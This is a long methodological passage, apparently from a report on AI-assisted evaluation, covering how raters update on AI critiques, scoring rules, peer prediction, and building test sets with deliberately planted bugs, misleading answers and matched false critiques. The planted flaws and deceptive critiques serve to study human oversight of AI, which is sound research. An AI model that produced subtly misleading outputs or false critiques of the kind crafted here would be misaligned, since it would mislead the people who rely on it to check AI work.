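A critique that is three times as likely if B is better than if A is better should take a rater's confidence in A from 50% to 25%, but from 95% only to 86%. Changes in odds are therefore easier to compare than changes in percentage points. A rater who moves from 80% to 70% has lowered the odds from 4 to 2.33, which treats the critique as only 1.7 times as likely if B is better. This is about half the justified change on a logarithmic scale, where the effects of successive critiques add up. The calculation fails for raters who say 0% or 100%, because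 no amount of evidence can shift odds of zero or infinity, so the analyst has to cap such answers, for example at 1% and 99%.

A ratio of 3 could come from the critic's record. Suppose an annotation team has verified verdicts for 200 pairs, and the rater chose wrongly in 100 of them. If the critic claimed a crash in the chosen program for 60 of those pairs and for 20 of the other 100, the claim is three times as likely when the choice is wrong. This ratio applies to a rater who can't check the claim. A rater who runs the program on an empty list and sees it crash has much stronger evidence that the choice was wrong, and one who finds that the claim is false has almost no evidence of that. A rater who had already noticed the bug shouldn't change their rating, because they took the bug into account in the pre-rating.

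The ratio is usually unknown, because few teams have such a record and the record changes with the critic's instructions. A critic told to attack whatever the rater chose will always produce a critique, so receiving one is no evidence that the choice was wrong. Raters who never learn the correct answers can't estimate the ratio themselves either.

Knowing the ratio might help less than one would hope. Healy and Kagel asked pairs of people which of two jars a coloured marble came from, a problem in which the pairs could calculate the likelihoods exactly. After one marble, 54% to 73% of the pairs gave a wrong probability, depending on how the experimenters paid them. After two marbles, at least 93% did. A rater who stops short of 57% may be bad at this kind of calculation rather than attached to the first answer.

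### Paying for the true probability

If a gold label will later show which answer is better, the experimenter can pay raters according to how close their probability was. But paying them in proportion to the probability they gave the better answer rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, someone who says 80% for A gets 80 cents if A is better and 20 cents if B is. A rater whose true probability for A is p and who reports q expects to earn pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) dollars. Whenever p is above 50%, this increases with q, so the rater maximizes expected earnings by reporting 100%. The rater in the example would report 100% both before and after the critique, and the data would not show the 23-point change.

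The quadratic score fixes this. It is 1 − (q − x)², where x is 1 if A is better and 0 if B is. Healy's lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods*, derive the best report by writing out the expected score:

expected score = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²] = 1 − p + 2pq − q²

The slope of this expression in q is 2(p − q), which is positive when the report is below the true probability and negative when it is above, so the expected score peaks at q = p. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. Any other report lowers the expected score by (q − p)². A rater whose confidence has dropped to 57% but who repeats the original 80% loses about 0.05 on average, while misreporting by 10 percentage points loses only 0.01.

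Paying this score in money works for people who care only about their average earnings. A rater at 80% who reports honestly gets 0.96 if A is better and 0.36 if B is, for an average of 0.84. Reporting 50% pays 0.75 either way, and a cautious rater may prefer to report that or something close to it. Hossain and Okui used a fixed prize instead in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the rater wins if their squared error is smaller than that number. A score of 0.96 then means a 96% chance of the prize. Since the only outcomes are winning and not winning, anyone who wants the prize should maximise their chance of getting it, however they feel about risk. The first experiments with this rule found more accurate reports than with the quadratic score paid in money. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh got the same result in *Replication* (2020), with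 a separate group using each rule.

The binarized rule still assumes that people combine their uncertainty about the answers with the chances on the screen. A price list avoids this assumption. Each of its 100 rows offers a choice between "the prize if A is better" and "the prize with a chance of 1%", then 2%, and so on. A rater who thinks A is 57% likely to be better should switch to the second option just after 57%. The rater gets the option they chose in one randomly selected row, so a false switching point can only leave them with a worse option on some rows.

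### Do people answer more truthfully when they know the incentives?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on a question with a known answer. They told students the chance that the computer would pick a red urn over a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report that chance. They told everyone that reporting truthfully gave the best chance of winning $8. They also showed some students the exact chance of winning for each report.

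Those who saw the numbers gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. The false reports tended to be closer to 50% than the true chance was. Reporting 70% when the true chance of red is 80% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. Several students described hedging like this on purpose, and one stuck mostly to 50% because it gave a 75% chance of winning either way. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%, still above the rate among people who hadn't seen the numbers.

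When raters pull their reports towards 50%, their measured updates shrink. If every report were a third closer to 50%, the rater's 80% would become 70%, the 57% would become 55%, and a justified change of 23 points would look like 15. An experimenter would conclude that raters underreact to critiques when they had only been guarding against a low payment.

Healy and Kagel got different results. Their participants answered alone and in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a number through a chat window, and the researchers could look for deliberate misreporting in the chats. With full details of the binarized rule on screen, 96.6% of individuals correctly reported a 60% chance of drawing a red marble, and 84.8% correctly gave 50% for a coin flip. The 61 pairs answered 11 questions each, and only 8 of their 671 answers differed from a belief they had stated. Another 30 pairs were given the flawed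 rule that rewards saying 100%, and all still answered the marble question correctly. People may dislike lying, or give little thought to the incentives.

The results may disagree because the screens differed. Danz and colleagues had people click on a slider, with the winning chances changing as they moved it, while Healy and Kagel had them type a number. Healy and Kagel describe their follow-up as a test of robustness rather than an exact repeat. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa's *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* uses the original laboratory data, which can't show whether a different screen would have changed the result. The chats also give Danz and colleagues some support. Under the binarized rule, 18 of the 61 pairs either experimented with the payoff calculator or departed from a stated belief, compared with 5 of 61 under the price list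 and none of the 31 who saw no payment details.

Evidence from online participants, who most resemble crowdworkers, favours simple methods. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that the binarized rule took more time and effort than just asking, and produced larger errors. In a broader review of experiments, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz and colleagues concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

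Both camps tell participants that honesty gives them the best chance of winning. It seems sensible for an annotation experiment to do the same, to leave the payoff numbers off the rating screen, and to provide the formula on request. Only one of the 60 students who hadn't seen the numbers asked for the formula.

### Paying for two ratings

Paying for both the pre-rating and the post-rating gives raters a new way to hedge, or accept lower average pay in return for certainty. Suppose a rater earns $1 for each correct choice, has already picked A, and is now 57% sure that A is correct. Picking A again gives a 57% chance of earning $2 in total and a 43% chance of earning nothing, an average of $1.14. Switching to B guarantees a total of $1, because one of the two choices must be right. A cautious rater may therefore switch to B, and in the data this looks the same as a switch made because the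 critique was persuasive.

Paying for only one of the two ratings, chosen at random afterwards, means that a rater can no longer guarantee a dollar by voting once for each answer. A rater who votes for A twice now has a 57% chance of winning, while one who switches has a 50% chance (½ × 57% + ½ × 43%), so switching is a worse bet. The experimenter can double the prize to keep the average payment the same. Danz and colleagues used this method when they asked for three guesses, one before any evidence and two after successive draws from the urn, and paid for at most one.

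Hedging seems to be rare. Healy's survey lists one experiment that tested for it across tasks and found none, and another that found very little. But random payment costs nothing extra, and it is better than paying for the post-rating alone. A rater whose pay doesn't depend on the first answer may give it little thought, and some of the critique's apparent effect would then come from the rater starting to pay attention.

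### When nobody can check the answer

Many preference pairs will never have a gold label. For these pairs, peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. Paying for plain agreement doesn't work, because anyone with an unusual opinion would do better to report the usual one, and raters who all answered "A" every time would earn the maximum. A common remedy is to pay for agreement on the same pair and subtract the rate of agreement on unrelated pairs. Raters who always answer "A" agree 100% of the time on both, so they earn nothing.

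The usual guarantee is that truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning each rater does best by being honest if everybody else is honest, but other equilibria can exist. *Carrot and Stick* (2024), which designs such payments for pairwise comparisons, notes that a mechanism with no outside information can't distinguish honest raters from raters who all swap their answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and others in which participants on a crowdwork site saw the possible payments and quickly coordinated on dishonest equilibria that paid better. Participants answered more truthfully when they were simply asked, with no payment for the answer.

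Two further assumptions fit badly with raters who have read a critique. Many mechanisms treat an opinion as either A or B. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) shows that when opinions come in degrees, raters close to the dividing line, such as one who is 57% confident in A, may gain by misreporting. Most mechanisms also rely on raters valuing each extra point of score equally. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, drop this assumption and seek payments that give honest raters at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as they would have with any other strategy. They prove that one method achieves this when there are only two possible answers.

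A critique that everyone reads weakens the incentive for honesty more. Suppose honest raters agree 80% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on unrelated pairs, so they earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If they all instead pick whichever answer the critique favours, and critiques favour each side equally often, they agree 100% of the time on the same pair and still 50% of the time on unrelated pairs. They then earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the payment rewards following the critique whether or not it is sound. Comparing each rater with someone who saw no critique removes this reward but creates one for ignoring the critique. A rater who has just learned about a hidden bug expects the other person to have missed it, and so has a reason to stay with A.

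The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns

log(share who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. If 30% of raters choose B and everyone predicted 20%, B earns log(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41, and A earns log(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Honesty pays because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Those who prefer B expect more people to prefer B than the rest do, so from where they stand, B looks likely to beat the average prediction.

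The proof assumes a large group of raters in which no one's answer is more informative about the others than anyone else's, but preference datasets often have only a few raters per pair. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a case from 2012 in which the serum fails with three respondents, because answering honestly is no longer the best strategy and some people would expect to lose by taking part. The score can also fall without limit if someone predicts that 0% will choose an answer that somebody then chooses.

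Even when the serum works, it rewards honesty, not accuracy. If 60% of raters believe the false claim about negative numbers and switch to B, while the average prediction was 45%, B earns log(0.60 / 0.45) = 0.29 because those raters truthfully reported what they thought. The method does better when a few raters find a bug that most people miss, because the few can predict the others' mistake while the others don't expect anyone to choose B. If everyone makes the same mistake, their predictions don't differ in this way, so the method can't detect it.

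### Advice and "I don't know"

Payment has also done little to prevent overconfidence in AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

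In the first two experiments, which paid nothing for accuracy, people declined 36% and 44% of the time without AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could consult it. The other three experiments also tested stakes of 10 cents gained for a right answer, 10 cents lost for a wrong one and nothing for declining:

| | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
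| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Under these stakes, participants earn the most on average by answering only when they are at least 50% sure. In Study 4, where AI advice appeared unrequested, participants with AI got 79% of the questions wrong. By the payment rule, that is an average loss of 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for those without AI. With stakes, people who had AI advice consulted it less often when they had the choice, and more of their answers were right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

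Only Study 2 asked for confidence after each answer. Without stakes, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for those with it. People without AI also declined to answer much less often than in the other studies, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the confidence question encouraged guessing. Participants were not randomly assigned to get the question, so this is only a comparison between studies. Experimenters who want to include both a "cannot tell" option and a confidence rating should check whether either affects how people use the other.

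These participants read bare answers to trivia questions, and nobody has tested whether declining becomes just as rare when the AI is usually right. If critiques have a similar effect, they would turn some "cannot tell" pre-ratings into firm choices without making the ratings more accurate. The analyst should count those changes separately from switches between A and B.

A rise in confidence isn't a sign of better judgment in longer tasks either. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after. In the second of two experiments, the researchers randomly chose which of the 300 participants received AI advice. The advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and their own planning. The researchers had deleted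 a key step from every piece of advice. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. Because confidence in oneself and in the AI can rise together, a single question about confidence after a critique would not show whether raters trust their own reading of the code or the critic's.

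## Outputs with deliberately planted flaws

An experimenter has to know whether a flaw is real to judge whether a rater was right to believe a critique of it. One way to be sure is to plant the flaw, which means inserting an error into an output on purpose. If the experimenter also keeps a version without the error, a critique that points out the error is true of the flawed version and false of the other, so raters shouldn't lower their ratings of the version without the error because of it.

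### A flawed and a clean version of the weather program

Answer A, the one with the friendly explanation, stops with an error on days when the station sends no readings. Two extra lines at the start of the function fix it:

```
    if not readings:
        return None
```

The clean version's explanation also needs a sentence about the new lines. If the flawed version's explanation included that sentence, it would describe a check that isn't in the code, and raters could spot the flaw without reading the code.

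Raters then compare either the clean or the flawed version of A with Answer B. The clean A is better than B because it has the same check for an empty list and a much fuller explanation. The flawed A lacks the check, which makes it worse than B because the user had mentioned the empty days. Both groups read the same critique of A, that the program stops with an error when the list is empty. The critique is correct only for the group that saw the flawed A. Because the wording is identical, its length and tone can't explain any difference in how the groups respond.

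Here are some invented results, with separate raters in each cell:

| Share preferring Answer A | No critique | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version | 80% | 70% |
| Flawed version | 74% | 40% |

A loses 34 points when the critique is true and 10 points when it is false, so 24 points of the drop depend on whether the critique is true. Without the clean version, the experimenter would see only the 34-point drop and couldn't tell how much of it any confident objection would have caused. The 6-point gap in the first column is the effect of the flaw on raters who had no help.

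### Misleading summaries

OpenAI ran the first large experiment with planted flaws, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Writers posed questions about stories and articles and answered them in up to a paragraph. For some questions, the same writer produced both an honest answer and a misleading one. The misleading answer had to be clearly and seriously wrong but take readers a long time to catch, for example by contradicting a hard-to-find detail or omitting something important. In one story, soldiers come for a girl's father, but the misleading answer says they come for her mother. The writer then recorded the intended critique of the misleading answer, usually just one.

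Other people listed every fault they could find in an answer. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques by an AI model, which they could adopt or edit. Those who saw critiques listed about 50% more faults, but someone who reads eight objections may accept several that are wrong. The number of faults listed therefore doesn't show whether the critiques helped or misled people.

The intended critiques largely solved this problem. The writers checked the lists for the flaws they had planted and found them 45% of the time when readers had AI critiques and 27% of the time when they did not. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 18-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. The writers also judged whether the other critiques were valid, and the valid share was about the same with help (71%) as without (73%). Readers with help listed 0.96 valid critiques per answer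 and readers without it listed 0.62, which implies that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer.

Raters may also find a flaw without lowering their rating for it. In the story about the soldiers, the reader with AI help marked the error as critical but still gave the answer 7 out of 7, possibly by mistake. AI help lowered the average rating of answers written by the AI from 5.6 to 4.9, but nobody had planted flaws in those answers, so we can't know how much of the drop was deserved.

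The honest answers are close to being flawless versions of the answers with planted flaws, but the two texts can differ in other ways too, and honest answers have faults of their own. For example, one reader criticised the honest answer about the soldiers for leaving out the girl's search for her father's gloves.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried a task closer to preference rating, in which people compared answers and the gold label came from five people working without help. Human-written critiques improved raters' choices, but the gains from model-written critiques were small enough to be due to chance. The team dropped the task because it needed far more labelling. The gold label was also poorly suited to measuring whether critiques help, because if most unaided people miss a flaw, a rater who catches it thanks to a critique is marked wrong.

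### Tampering with code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, planted flaws in programs that ChatGPT had written. They called the procedure tampering:

1. A contractor edits the program to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor runs an AI critic on the altered program and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
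4. The contractor compares three AI critiques with their own description of the bug, scoring each on matters such as whether it names the bug and whether it invents others.

The team didn't strictly enforce the third step, but the step made the bugs noticeably subtler, for the researchers as well as for the critic. In experiments on raters, the step has the drawback of selecting bugs that the critic tends to miss, so the same critic will look less helpful than it would on an ordinary sample of bugs.

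A written description of the planted flaw lets everyone check for the same thing. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique named the known bug than on the critique's other qualities, such as whether it contained nitpicks.

McAleese and colleagues also collected natural bugs, which raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers during normal work. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to catch. The difference in difficulty arises partly because the third step removes easy bugs and the natural set contains only bugs that someone had already found. Neither set includes natural bugs that nobody notices.

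On the natural bugs, the AI's critiques contained many more invented problems and nitpicks than human ones. Contractors who edited AI critiques produced fewer of these than the AI alone but more than humans working alone, and their critiques were about as comprehensive as the AI's. They evidently removed some false claims and left others in. These figures are less reliable than those on planted bugs, because raters had to judge whether each extra problem in a critique was real.

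Newer models have long surpassed those used in both OpenAI papers, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about current critics. The construction methods remain more relevant, except perhaps the third step, because a strong critic might rarely miss a bug that a contractor can think up. The experimenter would then have to use people to test how subtle a bug is.

### Planted errors in AI advice

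In several recent experiments, researchers planted the error in the AI's advice instead of in the output. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experts score 12 teaching videos on ten five-point scales. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered its scores.

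The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct score (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own. That is usually the right response, since spotting a wrong score gives an expert no reason to revise. Measuring revisions alone would therefore have missed most of the experts' ability to tell good scores from bad ones, so it is worth asking raters separately whether they agree with a critique. The study had no re-rating control, so some of the revisions may be ordinary drift.

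*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a medical trial that aimed to measure how far physicians over-rely on ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked on six invented cases. They were randomly assigned to a group that could consult error-free suggestions or one that could consult suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. Those with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Both groups had the same cases, so harder cases can't explain the gap. But the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice, and separating them would take a third group with no advice.

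### Choosing the flaws

A planted flaw has to be serious enough to reverse the preference, so a misspelt word in A's explanation would be too minor. People who don't know which flaws are planted need to check severity separately. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 programs for 29 developers to review, with or without a review from GPT-4. Two outside developers gave the planted issues an average severity of 2.2 out of 3, compared with 1.8 for the other issues that unaided reviewers found and 1.6 for those that GPT-4 added.

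A planted flaw should be one that raters usually miss on their own but can confirm once they read a critique that describes it. If they notice the flaw before reading the critique, their first rating will already reflect it, and they will have no reason to change it. If they can't confirm the flaw even with the critique in front of them, the experiment measures only how much they trust the critic.

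The missing check for an empty list is easy to confirm. Unfortunately, the same critique is equally easy to refute on the clean version, where the check is the first thing in the function. A subtler flaw would suit both versions better. Suppose the program goes through the readings by position. The clean version has the first of these lines and the flawed version has the second:

```
for i in range(1, len(readings)):
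for i in range(1, len(readings) - 1):
```

The second line skips the last reading, so the program is wrong only on days when the last reading is the highest, and a quick test would probably miss the error. The criticism that the loop stops one reading too early is correct for the second line but also sounds plausible for the first, because Python leaves out the end of a range. To reject it for the first line, a rater has to remember that positions start at zero.

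A pilot without critiques shows how often people find each flaw unaided. In a study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them failed to deal with the errors adequately. A critique could help many reviewers with flaws like these. But a pilot with 20 people gives only a rough figure. If 6 of them find a flaw, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

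Planting several flaws in one output yields more data per rater, but a critique of one flaw can affect whether raters notice the others. Tufano and colleagues planted between one and seven issues in each program, and GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of them on average. Developers who started from those reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers with no review, because they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and found hardly any more planted issues themselves. Several flaws per output are useful for studying what critiques lead raters to overlook, but one is better for studying rating changes because the experimenter then knows which flaw the change should reflect.

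The share of flawed items affects what raters expect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, meant to establish trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Raters who have already come across several planted flaws will probably be more suspicious than these radiologists, who started with only correct suggestions.

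### Checking the clean version and hiding the edit

An output with no planted flaws usually still has some flaws. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, two researchers and a professional developer checked the programs before any issues were planted. Reviewers without AI help still reported an average of 7.7 issues per program, although only four were planted and they typically found about half of those. Most of the other issues were presumably minor or matters of taste. "Clean" therefore has to mean that experts found nothing serious enough to change which output is preferred.

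Planted flaws also need checking. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores because the experts didn't clearly agree on the right score or because the video alone wasn't enough to determine it.

Raters might also recognise a planted flaw by the way it was inserted. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into research papers, and human raters who read 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Those percentages are hard to interpret without ratings of unedited passages, because research papers already contain clumsy transitions.

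McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace. Larger models did better, but they could have done so either by detecting signs of editing or by finding the bug. Sham edits can separate these two explanations. The contractor who plants the bugs also makes harmless changes, such as renaming a variable, to some clean programs, and the experimenter tests whether people can tell these programs from untouched ones. Neither kind contains a planted bug, so anyone who can tell them apart is responding to the editing. Pairing each bugged program with a sham-edited version, rather than an untouched one, then gives both versions similar traces of editing.

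### Planted flaws and real ones

The main objection to planted flaws is that they may not resemble the mistakes AI systems make. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from natural ones. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reviews earlier research with mixed results. One study found that AI-written code shares common mistakes with human-written code, while another catalogued ten bug patterns that differ from human ones.

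A person who plants a bug usually changes one place and can describe the problem in a sentence, whereas real bugs can involve many lines and be hard to explain. Raters may well accept a sound critique of a planted bug more readily than one of a real bug, in which case experiments with planted bugs would overstate the hit rate for real ones.

Adding natural errors that experts have found is a sensible reply, but such errors can be scarce. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invented procedure in an audit of 50 AI drafts of emergency department notes. Physicians writing the notes by hand had left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so the omissions may not count as errors. At one clear error per 50 drafts, collecting 100 errors would mean auditing about 5,000 drafts, and the collection would still lack the errors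 that experts miss.

Automatic tests can replace the experts for some programs. McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to contest problems and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. AI critiques made no significant difference, although the team's critics had found more planted bugs than contractors did. The contest problems were hard and the critic was an early version, so this isn't a clean comparison of natural and planted flaws, but it is a reason not to assume that success with one carries over to the other.

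Without planted flaws or another gold label, researchers can't tell whether a critique that lowers a rating has corrected the rater or misled them. In another test, the same team ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic named a problem, contractors who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters scored "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of the gap must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic named a problem. The rest could be real errors that the first rater missed or false claims that the second rater believed, and the data can't separate them.

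An experiment can include both planted and natural flaws, matched for severity, and report a hit rate for each kind. An output with a natural error can also have a clean twin, because an expert who finds the error can correct it and change nothing else. The clean weather program was made this way, by adding two lines to Answer A, which had lacked the check from the start.

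## Building sets of sound and unsound critiques

Planting a flaw in an answer ensures that the answer is bad, but people can still criticise it for the wrong reason. Saunders and colleagues therefore labelled each critique separately by whether it pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. One of their test tasks asks for the sum of 505,579 and 900,050 and gives the answer as 1,505,629. The correct sum is 1,405,629, so the critique "the sixth digit from the right should be 4" is correct, and a short program can confirm it. The critique "the fifth digit from the right should be 4" is false, but an experimenter who labelled critiques only by whether they judged the answer correctly would count it as sound, because it also implies that the answer is wrong.

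AI judges, too, can reach the right verdict for poor reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a request for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred Response B, partly because Response A never named the product and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred B, but it praised B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without counting any characters. None of its reasons matched the four on the expert's list, while OpenAI's o3 matched three. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of human reasons on average. (A reason that isn't on the list can still be true, so this figure measures overlap with the experts rather than soundness.)

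A critique can be coherently reasoned and still be unsound. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when AI judges' verdicts disagreed with the human label, about two-thirds of the judges' explanations still supported those verdicts.

### Five kinds of unsound critique

In the weather-station example, Answer A crashes on an empty list and Answer B doesn't. Each of these critiques of A is unsound:

| Kind | Critique of Answer A | Problem |
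|---|---|---|
| False claim | "It returns the wrong temperature when every reading is below zero." | The function handles negative numbers correctly |
| True but irrelevant | "It can't tell the user the day's lowest reading." | The user asked for the highest, and B can't do this either |
| True but minor | "The explanation misspells 'temperature'." | The spelling has no effect on the program |
| Invalid inference | "It looks at each reading only once, so it can miss the highest." | Looking once at each reading is enough |
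| Right verdict for the wrong reason | "On a day with no readings it returns zero, which looks like a real temperature." | The function stops with an error instead |

All five critiques favour B, the better answer. A set also needs unsound critiques that favour the worse answer, or a rater who believed every critique would look accurate. The fifth kind is best analysed separately, because checking its claim about zero reveals the crash.

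False claims are common in real criticism. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students assess reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed were incorrect or relied on an incorrect premise.

Ryu and colleagues noticed that people's labels diverged when a critique mixed true and false premises, or relied on an unstated false one, because each person weighed the premises differently. They used an AI model to write out each critique's premises, including the unstated ones, and had people score them individually. AI models agreed with the human labels more closely when scoring individual premises than when scoring whole critiques. Writing out premises also exposes invalid inferences. For example, the critique that A "looks at each reading only once" depends on the unstated premise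 that finding the highest reading takes more than one look, which is easy to recognize as false when written out.

### Writing matched pairs

If the unsound critiques are longer or vaguer than the sound ones, raters can reject them without looking at the code. The experimenter can prevent this by writing a sound and an unsound critique of each output and matching them in length, tone, specificity and confidence. The critiques of Answer A about the empty list and about negative readings become such a pair with slight rewording:

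- **Sound:** "The function takes the first reading before checking that the list has one. On a day with no readings, it stops with an error."
- **Unsound:** "The function takes zero as its top value before it looks at the readings. On a day with only negative readings, it returns zero."

Each critique has 24 words, makes one claim about the code without hedging, and describes one kind of day on which the program would fail. The two would also be about equally important if true, which is easy to overlook when matching critiques. If the false critiques alleged only trivial faults, a rater could ignore them without noticing that they were false. Experts should therefore answer "If this were true, would it change which answer is better?" for every critique, including the false ones.

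If some critiques come from people and others from AI systems, each source should supply both sound and unsound ones. Otherwise raters could learn to recognise the source by its style and use that to guess whether a critique is sound. A single editor can then edit all the critiques into the same style, as long as somebody checks that the edits haven't changed the critiques' claims.

The experimenter should next test whether surface features alone predict whether a critique is labelled sound or unsound. This means fitting a simple statistical model to features such as word count, hedging words and the number of figures mentioned, then testing it on critiques of outputs that weren't used to fit it. With equal numbers of sound and unsound critiques, guessing gives 50% accuracy. In a test on 200 critiques, anything between about 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing. People who read the critiques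 without the outputs should also do no better than guessing. If they do, the critiques that revealed their labels need rewriting.

Matching removes cues that raters could legitimately use at work. If a critic's false claims tend to be vague, raters are right to distrust its vague claims. Matched pairs measure how well raters check a critique against the output, but to learn how raters would do with a particular critic, the experimenter needs a random sample of that critic's ordinary critiques.

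### Labelling truth and importance

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows that critiques are hard to label reliably. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-level scale. For correct criticisms that were at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Where two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time but on its significance only 59.9% of the time.

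The labels for correctness are also less reliable than the 85.8% agreement rate suggests. The scientists called most criticisms correct, so two people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. If both scientists were equally strict, the published agreement statistics imply that when one called a criticism correct, the other agreed about 92% of the time, but when one called it incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. A single expert's opinion is therefore a weak basis for labelling a critique unsound. It is better to write false critiques deliberately and confirm that they are false, for example by running the program on negative numbers.

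Labellers should not know who wrote a critique, because those who expect AI reviewers to be wrong may mark their criticisms more harshly. The AI reviewers in this study set out each criticism as a claim followed by quotations with comments, so the scientists could probably tell their criticisms from human ones. Labellers should also answer separate questions about whether a critique is true and whether it is important. If they are asked only whether it is "good", they may reject a true critique for being minor, and nobody could later tell why they rejected it.

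Dropping critiques on which labellers disagree makes the remaining labels much more accurate. If two labellers each make independent mistakes on 10% of critiques, they will agree on 82% of them, and only about 1.2% of those agreed labels will be wrong. Real disagreement can remove far more than the 18% dropped in this example. Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 350 pairs of creative-writing samples and were left with 207 after dropping the disputed ones. In *Metag* (2026), pairs of annotators matched reviewers' requests to changes in the revised papers and chose identical sets of changes in only 37% of 575 cases.

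Disputed critiques are probably the hardest to judge, so leaving them out will make raters seem more discerning than they would be in ordinary work. The experimenter can exclude these critiques from the main comparison but still show some to raters and report separately how often the raters changed their ratings.

Careful labelling also takes time. The students in Ryu and colleagues' study spent 244 hours on 657 review points, or about 22 minutes per point, shared among three people.

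### Honest and deceptive explanations

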